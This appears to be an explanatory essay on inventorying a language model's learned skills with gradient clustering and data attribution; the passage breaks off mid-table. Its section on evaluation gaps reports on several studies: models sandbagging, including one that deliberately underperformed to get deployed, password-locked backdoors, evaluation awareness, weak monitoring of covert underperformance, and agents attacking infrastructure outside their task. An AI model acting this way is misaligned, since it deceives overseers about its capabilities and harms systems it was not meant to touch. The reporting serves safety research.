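# Gradient and Data-Attribution Methods for Inventorying a Model's Learned Skills

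## What would a skill inventory tell us that tests do not?

A skill inventory is a list of the skills an AI model has learned, drawn from the model itself or its training data rather than from tests. Nobody has yet produced a complete one for a large language model. Developers find out what such a model can do mainly by setting it tasks and scoring its answers. These tests cover only the tasks somebody thought to set, but the model learns from far more text than its developers could read, so it may have skills that nobody has tested. Some researchers therefore look for skills in the gradients that training produces and in the links between a model's behaviour and particular training documents.

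### Parameters, loss and gradients

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function, and a modern model has billions of them. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

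The gradient is a list of how much the loss on an example would change if each parameter changed slightly. For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, *w*₁ and *w*₂, both currently equal to 1. Its prediction is *w*₁ times the first input plus *w*₂ times the second, and its loss is the square of the error.

| Example | Inputs | Target | Prediction | Loss | Gradient | Loss after one training step on A |
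|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 5 | 4 | 1 | (−6, −2) | 0.64 |
| B | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | 4 | (−8, −4) | 3.46 |
| C | (1, −3) | −1 | −2 | 1 | (−2, 6) | 1 |

The −6 in the first row means that raising *w*₁ by 0.01 would lower the loss on A by about 0.06. A training step moves every parameter slightly against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, a step on A moves *w*₁ to 1.06 and *w*₂ to 1.02. This lowers the loss on both A and B, even though the step didn't use B, and leaves the loss on C unchanged.

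Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, explains the difference. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The gradients of A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so whatever the model learns from A also applies to B. The gradients of A and C have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.

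The same arithmetic works on real models, with much longer lists. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) computed one gradient for each of 5,000 training documents, using a small language model with 2.2 million trainable parameters, so each gradient was a list of 2.2 million numbers. Rosser writes that documents that call for similar computations tend to produce similar gradients. An inventory built from gradients depends on this tendency.

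In pretraining, a large model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and text written by other models, followed by fine-tuning to turn the result into an assistant with particular values. Fine-tuning can change what a model shows in its answers without erasing what it learned in pretraining.

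### Skills, capabilities and tendencies

A skill is something a model has learned that lowers its error on a recognisable group of examples. Closing brackets in code and carrying digits in addition are both skills. A capability is a task that the model can perform when properly prompted, and it usually combines many skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That capability presumably draws on reading code, knowing how programs handle memory, and noticing when an attempt has failed. Many honest programmers have all of these skills too, so an inventory could list every one correctly and the reader would still have to work out what the model can do by combining them.

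A tendency concerns what a model does when several actions are open to it, rather than what it is able to do. For example, a model may be able to break into a computer but never try, or it may try constantly and fail. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists capabilities and propensities separately among the things the company's staff consider when they identify risks.

### How developers use dangerous-capability evaluations

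A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping with a cyberattack. Developers run these evaluations before release and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Google's procedure is fairly typical. Staff analyse the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and work out the minimal set of capabilities it would need, which Google calls a Critical Capability Level. "Early warning evaluations" then estimate how close a model is to that level. A model that crosses an alert threshold may reach the level before the next full assessment, so crossing it leads to a closer analysis and a response plan. Google normally does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. The April 2026 version of the procedure covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation,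 and a fourth domain that combines automated AI research with misalignment.

Test scores can affect how a model is released. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic regards as notable. On a separate virology test that includes images, the model scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Partly on this evidence, Anthropic treated the model as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and released the general-access version with biological safeguards. Anthropic continued this practice with the successor model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that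 apply for access.

OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra's training data might have included those flaws, so staff built a second test from 20 flaws that became public more recently, and experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the level it calls Critical. This contributed to its decision to hold back parts of the development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections.

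When tests miss a capability, a developer can underestimate the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) points out that the developer may then release it with fewer safeguards than it needs, and that neither users nor outside parties will understand the risk.

### Four ways to miss a capability

**A skill may have no test.** Google's procedure bases its capability levels and evaluations on foreseeable paths to harm, so a path that nobody foresaw has neither. Google's staff are still looking for other risk domains, but nobody can say how much the current four leave out.

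Documented cases are understandably scarce, since an untested capability has no score. The closest recent case involves a missing test for a tendency rather than a capability. AI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a new test based on the incident, adding decoy targets to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. In runs without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys 56% of the time, while Astra, a later model, never did. OpenAI found Astra much better at cyberattack, so a lack of ability can't explain its result. A list of skills would therefore have wrongly ranked Astra as the more dangerous model in this respect.

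**Elicitation was too weak.** Elicitation is the prompting, tools or training used to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats evaluation scores as a lower bound because better prompting, more fine-tuning or longer runs might bring out more capability. The gap can be wide. On a test in the same document with 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge involved in creating biological threats, Astra scored 63.33%, against an expert baseline of 80%. But it had declined to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90.00%.

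That is a rise from 38 to 54 questions out of 60. The higher figure is an upper bound, because the model would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong. The true score and the threshold both lie between the two figures. Anthropic had the same problem with its biology evaluations and took several scores from a "helpful-only" version of the model, a copy without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

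A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team fine-tuned five models. Some were "password-locked", meaning they did badly on certain evaluations unless the input contained a password. Others were decoys that kept their full performance. A blue team had to judge which models had hidden capabilities, and on which evaluations. The exercise shows that an evaluation can miss a capability behind a trigger, but because the red team added the locks on purpose, it gives no estimate of how often ordinary training produces one.

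**The model underperforms on purpose.** Researchers call this sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and it stated the need to underperform in its written reasoning. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which researchers instructed the model to answer certain questions incorrectly. A low score in that experiment shows that the model followed instructions, and is much weaker evidence of strategic behavior.

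Evidence from current models is mixed. In a light check of visible behaviour, Anthropic had a grader model read 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1 taking dangerous-capability evaluations, and none scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. OpenAI reports that Astra can underperform when instructed to, and that its monitors would probably not catch covert underperformance reliably. Models also increasingly recognise tests. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from a behavioural audit. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, readings of the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The audit covered conduct, not dangerous capabilities, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made behaviour better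 or worse.

A refusal cannot leave a gap in a gradient-based inventory as it does in a test, because the gradient does not depend on the model's answer. A researcher supplies a text, measures the model's loss on it and computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters. Refusal training may well alter the loss, however. Hidden behaviours that need a trigger are harder to detect. If none of the supplied texts contains the trigger, the parameters behind the behaviour may barely affect the loss, and the gradients will then give little sign of them.

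### What an inventory would need

An inventory needs a unit to count, but it is not obvious whether addition is one skill or several, or whether correcting a short sentence and correcting a long one are the same skill. Rosser's method sorts gradients into shared directions called atoms, and it returned 500 atoms because Rosser had chosen that number. Grammar correction appeared three times among the 50 best-defined atoms. An inventory whose length depends on a setting can still be useful, but its length is not a count of what the model knows.

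The inventory also needs to cover rare skills, since the dangerous ones may well be rare. If one training document in a million draws on some skill, a random sample of 5,000 documents has about a 0.5% chance of including any of them. Rosser concedes that 5,000 documents may not cover rare behaviours. Larger samples help but need more compute.

The labels must be both understandable and correct. One of Rosser's atoms is labeled "systematic refusal", but the documents behind it show the model replying "Please provide the input" when an instruction comes with nothing to work on. A safety team would naturally take the label to mean that the model turns down harmful requests, and would notice the mistake only by going back to the documents.

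Finally, an inventory needs to measure how strong each skill is. Developers act on thresholds, such as a score of 0.80, and an entry that only names a skill, such as "virology protocols", doesn't show whether a model meets one. The natural measure is how much the skill lowers the loss on its group of examples. Using this measure to estimate the chance of completing a long task is a further problem, because one weak step can make the whole task fail.

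### Searching with and without a query

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given model behaviour. Most attribution methods begin with a query, the output or behaviour the researcher wants to explain. Influence functions are one such method, and they estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more or less weight. The standard procedure compares every query with every document, so a thousand queries and a million documents require a billion comparisons.

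A more serious objection than cost is that a method of this kind cannot surface behaviours its user did not think to ask about, as Rosser points out. Tests have the same limitation. Language models can easily write more tests for other models, but a person or a model still has to think of each question.

Query-free discovery looks for behaviours without specifying one in advance. In gradient clustering, for instance, a researcher computes a gradient for each document in a collection, groups the documents whose gradients point the same way, and only then reads each group to see what its members share. Of the three examples in the table, this would group A and B and leave C alone, without anyone having to say beforehand what A and B had in common. Only a query-free method can find a behaviour that nobody thought to look for. It still requires human judgement, because people choose the documents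 and have to recognise what a group means. Once a reader has understood a group, the behaviour can serve as a query, and an attribution method can trace where in the training data it came from.

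## Are a model's skills separate units that can be counted?

A skill inventory would be easiest to compile if skills were separate units, each of which a model had either learned or not. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that they are, and calls these units quanta. If this is right, understanding a network reduces to listing its quanta, and the network has a definite number of them. Later work has kept parts of this picture but found that skills depend on one another and compete during training.

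The paper tries to reconcile two observations. As language models grow, their average loss falls smoothly along a power law, so each doubling in size removes the same fraction of the loss above some floor. On particular tasks, however, models sometimes go abruptly from failing to succeeding as they grow.

### The hypothesis and its arithmetic

The quantization hypothesis has three parts. The first is that a problem such as predicting text breaks down into a list of quanta, and a model's performance depends only on which of them it has learned. The second is that some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained model learns them in order of usefulness, and a larger model gets further down the list. The third is that the frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law, so a few quanta are used constantly and very many are rarely needed.

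Together these assumptions produce a smooth loss curve. Number the quanta from the most used to the least used, and suppose for now that each prediction depends on exactly one of them. The chance that a random prediction depends on quantum *k* is

*p*ₖ = *c* / *k*^(α+1)

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and *c* is a constant that makes all the chances add up to 1. Suppose also that the loss on a prediction is *b* if the model lacks the relevant quantum and a smaller number, *a*, if it has it. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

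*L*ₙ = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (the share of predictions that depend on quanta after *n*)

The floor is *a*, because even a model with every quantum would have that much loss. Everything above the floor, the excess loss, comes from the quanta still missing. Their share is the sum of *c* / *k*^(α+1) over every *k* greater than *n*. For large *n* an integral approximates this sum well, and the integral of 1 / *k*^(α+1) from *n* to infinity is 1 / (α*n*^α). Therefore

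*L*ₙ − *a* ≈ (*b* − *a*) × (*c* / α) × 1 / *n*^α

and the excess loss is proportional to *n*^−α. With α = 1, for example, a model with 10 quanta would lack the right one for 5.8% of predictions, and a model with 20 would lack it for 3.0%, or about half as many.

Michaud and colleagues connect this to model size by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. Doubling the parameters then doubles the number of quanta, so the excess loss follows the same power law in parameters as in quanta. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, rarer quanta need larger datasets, and the exponent for data becomes α / (α + 1).

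For real language models, α appears to be small. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. With that exponent, doubling the number of quanta would remove only about 6% of the excess loss (2^−0.083 ≈ 0.944), and halving the excess loss would take roughly 4,200 times as many quanta.

By the same formula, the thousand most-used quanta would cover only about 46% of predictions, and the million most-used about 70%. An inventory of a few hundred skills could therefore be correct and still leave out most of what a model uses to predict text. But these figures depend heavily on the theory being right and on the power law holding even for the least-used quanta.

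### A task built from separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on multitask sparse parity, an artificial task built from 500 separate subtasks. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is a 1, and its position selects the subtask. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among the other 100 bits, and the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1s, and 0 otherwise. The network must learn these positions from examples. The subtask frequencies followed a power law, with α set to 0.4.

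The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. On any one subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. The drops came at different points, roughly in order of subtask frequency, and the average loss across subtasks followed a smooth power law. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, later found the same pattern with 64 parity tasks. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median fall on a single task.

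This shows that learning can be sudden even when the curve is smooth. It is weak evidence that language skills are learned this way, because parity is close to all-or-nothing by construction. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits can still only guess the parity, since the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

### Most tokens seem to need several skills

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To see whether real text behaves like the parity task, Michaud and colleagues ran seven Pythia models, with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary), on about 10 million tokens. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law, but the largest model did not fit it well. They then traced how the loss on each token changed with model size.

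For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size. The researchers call these tokens monogenic, by analogy with a trait that depends on a single gene. More often, the loss improved at several sizes. If the hypothesis is true, such a token must benefit from several quanta that arrive at different scales, and the researchers call it polygenic. The losses also did not fall into two clear groups, whereas they do in the parity task.

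Polygenic tokens make an inventory harder to build. Predicting the next token in a conversation between two physicists takes grammar, some physics and a sense of who is speaking, so the token doesn't belong to any one skill. A method that sorts each token into a single group must either choose one of the token's skills or create a group for the combination. The clustering method in the same 2023 paper groups tokens by their gradients and assumes that every token is monogenic, an assumption Michaud and colleagues call likely unrealistic.

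The strength of each skill also becomes ambiguous. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on tasks that each combined two parities, one used only in that task and one shared with other tasks. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that knows neither parity can still learn that the answer is 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits (guessing a fair coin flip gives a loss of 1 bit). Knowing either parity alone lowers the loss to 0.50, and knowing both lowers it to zero. The same parity therefore seems to reduce the loss by 0.31 bits if the network learns it first, but by 0.50 if it learns it second. Minniti and colleagues saw the loss on one task pause near half a bit before falling to zero. An inventory that ranks skills by how much they lower the loss would therefore need to state which other skills it assumes the network already has.

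The hypothesis also risks being impossible to refute, because it counts a sudden drop in loss as one quantum and a gradual decline as many, so almost any falling curve fits. Michaud and colleagues concede that there may be no underlying discreteness. They also had only one training run at each model size, so some of the apparently monogenic tokens may just be noise. Averaging over several runs would help distinguish monogenic tokens from noise.

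### Skills depend on one another

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" (2023) treats quanta as independent, but it also suggests that a hierarchy, in which some skills require others, might be more realistic. Later evidence mostly supports this suggestion.

The most direct test on language models comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that skills emerge during pretraining in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations that use them. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They ran these tasks on models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 saved copies of each model from the first trillion tokens of its training.

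The order in which skills emerged was very similar across models. The rank correlation between pairs of models, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. Copying emerged first, and multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning emerged late. In 54 of 76 composite cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of its parts, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved the task of giving a word's first letter, so perhaps that task was a poor measure of the skill it was meant to isolate.

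The study also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would develop during training, using other tasks that produce similar internal activity in the model. The predictions were fairly good when the researchers used all the other tasks. When they used only simple tasks, the average error grew for every model, by 0.135 on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. So even a correct list of elementary skills leaves out some information about how combinations of those skills develop.

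Minniti and colleagues explain this order with a theory in which a model tends to learn a skill sooner if more examples need it and if it is easier to build from skills the model already has. For instance, raising a number to the eighth power is hard to learn directly but fairly easy for a network that can already square numbers. In one experiment, they kept the tasks the same and changed only how often each appeared. When composite tasks were about as common as the simpler tasks they built on, the networks learned the simpler tasks first. When the composite tasks were five times as common, the networks learned most of them first, apparently through a direct shortcut. Two models that pass the same tests could therefore have learned different skills and need different inventories.

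Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and Max Tegmark also studied hierarchy in *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (2025). They found that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill, and that skills are often spread across a network instead of occupying separate parts. Skills without clear boundaries within the network are harder to count, even when their effects on behaviour are easy to tell apart.

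### Skills compete during training

Skills can affect each other even when neither requires the other. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. If the tasks were independent, the rarer one should have taken about ten times as long to learn. It took about twice as long, and began to improve rapidly only after the network had finished learning the common one. They call this the domino effect.

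The proposed explanation involves the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. In their simplest form, some optimisers use only the sign of each entry in the gradient, not its size. While the common task's gradient is large, it determines nearly all the signs, and the rare task has almost no influence. Once the network has learned the common task, that gradient shrinks and the rare task's gradient determines the signs instead. So a sudden start to learning may reflect competition between tasks as well as something indivisible in the skill itself.

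The same paper describes a mathematical model in which each skill is a direction in parameter space and its level can rise gradually. If there are more skills than parameters, the directions have to overlap, and progress on one skill can help or harm another. This overlap also changes the scaling law. When skill frequencies are proportional to 1/*k*, the quantization model predicts an exponent of zero, meaning no power-law improvement from a larger network. The model with overlapping skills gave about 0.34, which happens to match the exponent that DeepMind researchers found for their Chinchilla language models. If skills overlap in this way, researchers can't infer their frequencies from a loss curve, and the coverage figures of 46% and 70% no longer have a basis.

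### Is the discreteness real?

The rival view is that learning is mostly smooth and that the steps come from how researchers choose to measure it. Under exact-match scoring, for example, if the chance of getting each token in a ten-token answer right rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of a perfect answer jumps from 11% to 60%. Schaeffer and others, cited in the 2023 paper, use this kind of effect to argue that many sudden abilities are artefacts of the scoring. The argument does not apply to the Pythia curves, which track loss directly, but it does apply to the Implicit Curriculum study, which counted a skill as present once exact-match accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

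Smooth learning could produce much of the ordering in that study. If a composite task needs two steps and the model gets each step right 85% of the time, both steps have passed a threshold of 80%, but the composite succeeds only about 72% of the time. The composite therefore emerges later, even though nothing was learned suddenly. When Liu and colleagues instead defined emergence as reaching a fraction of each model's own best score, the agreement between models dropped substantially. They argue that the fixed threshold is more meaningful because a weak model can reach its own low ceiling early. That is reasonable, but their results show the order in which skills are learned, not whether they are learned suddenly.

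Power laws don't settle whether skills are separate units either, because several theories without quanta predict them. One derives them from how finely a network can approximate a smooth function. Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* traces part of the loss to interference between features, which occurs because a model has to represent many more features than its internal width allows. This part is inversely proportional to the width. Liu attributes another part to layers that reduce error by averaging, much as averaging repeated measurements does.

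Still, some steps in real language models look genuine. Michaud and colleagues point to earlier work on induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. These components appear in a discrete transition during training. Minniti and colleagues cite work that found breakthroughs on particular groups of examples while the average loss stayed smooth. This evidence supports the conclusion that models learn some things suddenly, but nobody has shown that everything they learn comes in indivisible pieces. Michaud and colleagues wrote that assuming so was probably their riskiest assumption, and that a smooth process might explain language models more simply.

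In the most recent attempt to extract quanta from a trained network, the number of units also depended on the analyst's choices. Minniti and colleagues trained a small language model to turn numerals into English words, so that 123 becomes "one hundred twenty three". They looked for units that the network acquired at particular moments and used on particular examples. Their method adds units one at a time and stops when the next would explain too little. With the cut-off at 3%, they got 13 units, and a finer analysis used 22. A simplified model built from the 13 units chose the same next token as the original 84.7% of the time, so the units capture something real. But the method assumes that each example either uses a unit or does not, and the researchers have not yet tried it on natural language.

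### What an inventory could still mean

An inventory can be useful even if its skills can be divided further. Maps help people find their way, although geographers disagree about where one mountain ends and the next begins. But as with Rosser's 500 atoms, the number of entries would depend on the chosen level of detail.

If skills overlap, an inventory should allow each example to appear under several entries, with a measure of how much each skill contributes. The list should become a network linking each skill to the ones it builds on if skills depend on one another. These links could be more useful to a safety team than a count of skills, because they would show which parts of a dangerous capability a model already has. They would have to be derived from the particular model, though, since models trained on different data can have different skill structures for the same tasks.

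The most useful way to check an entry is to change things that shouldn't affect it, by changing the number of groups, drawing a new sample of text or retraining the model from a different random start. If the same group of examples reappears, it probably reflects something the model has learned. A group that appears at only one setting may be an accident of the method.

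## Does clustering gradients recover those skills?

In their 2023 paper on quanta, Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta in a trained language model by clustering 10,000 tokens by their gradients, a method they called Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG). QDG finds some recognisable skills, but many of its groups are hard to distinguish from those produced by simply sorting by output token.

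### Why similar gradients suggest a shared mechanism

The gradient for the connection between two neurons is the sending neuron's activity multiplied by how much the loss would change if the receiving neuron's input rose slightly. If the sending neuron was inactive, or the receiving neuron had no effect on the loss, the gradient is zero. An example therefore produces large gradient entries only in the parts of the network it uses, and two examples that use the same part should have large entries in the same places. Michaud and colleagues therefore treat similar gradients as a sign of a similar mechanism, though they call the measure crude.

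The inference can fail because the second number in the product depends on the correct answer. Two commas send similar error signals into the last layers, even if the model predicted them for different reasons. Conversely, a model might use the same mechanism to copy a name and a number from earlier in a text, but the two answers would send different signals. This may be why early versions of QDG had trouble grouping copied tokens.

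Examples that use the same mechanism can also have opposite gradients. In the two-parameter model from the first section, example A had a target of 5 and a gradient of (−6, −2). If the target were 3, the model would do the same calculation, but the gradient would be (6, 2), and the cosine similarity between the two gradients would be −1.

Unrelated mechanisms may have similar gradients if they share parameters. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) consider this sharing very likely in real models, because a network could hold fewer mechanisms if each needed its own parameters.

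### The method on six invented samples

Suppose a model has only five parameters. The first two continue sequences, the next two close brackets, and the last completes a stock phrase. QDG first computes the gradient of the loss on each token, then divides each gradient by its length so that only the direction matters.

| Sample | Text so far | Next token | Gradient | Normalised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
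| A | 3, 4, 5, | 6 | (3, 4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| B | vii, viii, | ix | (8, 6, 0, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0, 0) |
| C | print(x | ) | (0, 0, 3, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| D | (see page 12 | ) | (0, 0, 4, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| E | (1), (2), (3 | ) | (2, 4, 5, 6, 0) | (0.22, 0.44, 0.56, 0.67, 0) |
| F | Once upon a | time | (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |

Next comes the cosine similarity of every pair. For normalised gradients this is just the sum of the entry-by-entry products, so A and B score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Cosine similarities can be negative, which is awkward for the clustering step, so QDG converts them to angular similarities:

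angular similarity = 1 − arccos(cosine similarity) / π

The arccosine is the angle between the two gradients. The result is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. A and B are about 16 degrees apart, which gives 0.91.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| **B** | 0.91 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
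| **C** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| **D** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| **E** | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.50 |
| **F** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The last step is spectral clustering. It treats the samples as a network in which the link between each pair is as strong as their similarity, and looks for groups with strong links inside and weaker links between them. It computes eigenvectors of a rescaled version of the matrix. Each eigenvector gives every sample a number, and strongly linked samples tend to get similar numbers. In this example, the most informative eigenvector (after shifting and rescaling) gives about −0.8 to A and B, 1 to C and D, 0.5 to E, and 0 to F. The k-means algorithm then groups samples with similar numbers.

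The analyst has to choose the number of groups. With three, the groups are A and B; C, D and E; and F alone. With two, F joins A and B, although F ("Once upon a time") has nothing to do with counting. With four, the groups are the same as with three, except that E is separated from C and D. Nothing in the calculation favors one of these groupings over the others.

### What QDG found in 2023

Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to the smallest Pythia model they studied, which has 19 million parameters outside its vocabulary layers and is tiny by current standards. They used tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, but kept only those to which the model gave a probability above 90% (a loss below 0.1). They excluded tokens that the model could predict by copying a phrase from earlier in the text. They also ignored the gradients of the vocabulary layers, which may reflect the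 words themselves more than what the model does with them. They set the number of clusters to 400, an average of 25 tokens each.

Many but not all of the clusters showed a coherent behaviour. Most contained predictions of a single token, but when the researchers read them, they found that the predictions usually shared a reason as well. Some clusters captured more general rules, such as continuing a number sequence, where the correct token varied with the sequence. The researchers also tried QDG on a model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another seemed to involve choosing the right noun from earlier in the story.

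The paper doesn't count how many clusters were coherent. Liu and colleagues, who studied the order in which skills emerge, summarise the same work less favourably, saying that the units it finds often do not correspond to interpretable skills. The best evidence that gradients carry the right information comes from the parity task, where the true skills are known. In that task, examples from the same subtask had, on average, more similar gradients than examples from different subtasks.

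Michaud and colleagues also checked whether cluster sizes fit the quantization hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, Pythia's loss curve implies that cluster size should fall with rank along a line with a slope of about −1.08 on a log-log plot, so a cluster ten times further down the ranking would be about 12 times smaller. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, they measured a slope of about −1.24, which corresponds to a cluster about 17 times smaller. They put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, enough to cover the gap.

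This is weak support for the theory. On the parity task, the same method gave a slope of about −1.1 when the true value was −1.4, an error of 0.3 in the opposite direction. The difference between the predicted and measured slopes would also matter for an inventory, because with the steeper slope the thousand most-used quanta would cover about 83% of predictions rather than the 46% given in the previous section.

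### Looking inside the clusters

A cluster is a list of examples and does not show how the model makes its predictions. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) tried to show this using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. For each cluster, they estimated which features contributed most to the predictions and how those features affected one another. This gave them thousands of small circuits with almost no human input.

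They used a small Pythia model and tried clustering on several kinds of data, including the model's internal activations and its gradients. They clustered gradients for up to 100,000 tokens. Spectral clustering was impractical at that size, so they compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection and ran k-means on the results.

The circuits showed that a cluster can look like one skill and contain several mechanisms. In one cluster, the model predicted "to" before a verb, using one mechanism for phrases like "They were excited to" and another for phrases like "They asked us to". In a cluster of continued sequences, some features could increment many numbers and letters, while others responded only to a specific repeated item, such as a "3" that had followed the same word before. Since the clusters came from several kinds of input, gradients may not be the cause of these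 mixtures. But someone reading only the examples would have counted one skill in each case. Marks and colleagues call evaluating such clusters an important open problem.

### When the right groups are known

The most impressive accuracy figure for gradient clustering comes from Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*. They had a set of worked solutions to mathematics problems, some written by the model DeepSeek-R1 and the rest by GPT-OSS-120B. They computed the gradient of each solution using a third, smaller model, compressed the gradients and clustered them. The clusters matched the true authors with an F1 score of 98.7%. (F1 combines the share of a group's members that belong there with the share of the rightful members that the group includes, and a perfect score is 100%.)

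Finding unknown skills is much harder than sorting solutions by author. The researchers knew there were two authors, and each solution had exactly one, so they didn't have to choose a number of groups or handle overlap. A whole solution also gives many tokens' worth of evidence about its author's style, whereas QDG has to place each token separately. And the authorship of a solution isn't a skill of the model whose gradients the researchers used. Wu and colleagues don't compare the 98.7% with the result of a text-based method, and a program that looked only at the wording could well have matched it.

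They then clustered a mathematics dataset with no known groups. They trained models to treat each cluster as a separate way of solving problems, and divided the attempts at each new problem evenly among the clusters. With this method, the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct rose by up to 10%. The clusters were useful, but that does not show they were real categories. In an earlier experiment with number puzzles, the same training sometimes helped even when the researchers had split the data at random, though less than when they split it by search strategy.

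### Do gradients beat simpler ways of grouping?

Gradients take a lot of compute, so clustering them is worthwhile only if it reveals something that less demanding methods miss. The least demanding alternative to QDG is to sort tokens by the correct answer. Most of the 2023 clusters contained only one output token, so this would presumably reproduce much of the result. QDG improves on it only where it splits one token into several groups because it is correct for different reasons, or joins different tokens that follow one rule. The number-sequence cluster is an example of the second case, but the paper does not measure how common either case is.

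Another option is to cluster text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent what a text means. In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) compared this with clustering gradients for fine-tuning. With each method, they divided a training dataset into clusters and trained a small add-on, or "expert", for each cluster. A router then sent each new question to one expert. If a clustering groups examples that teach the model similar things, its experts should answer more accurately.

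The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The mixed dataset combined finance, creative writing, code and mathematics. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the compressed-gradient method, which combines the answers of several experts.

| Basis for the groups | Mixed dataset | GSM8K | MATH |
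|---|---|---|---|
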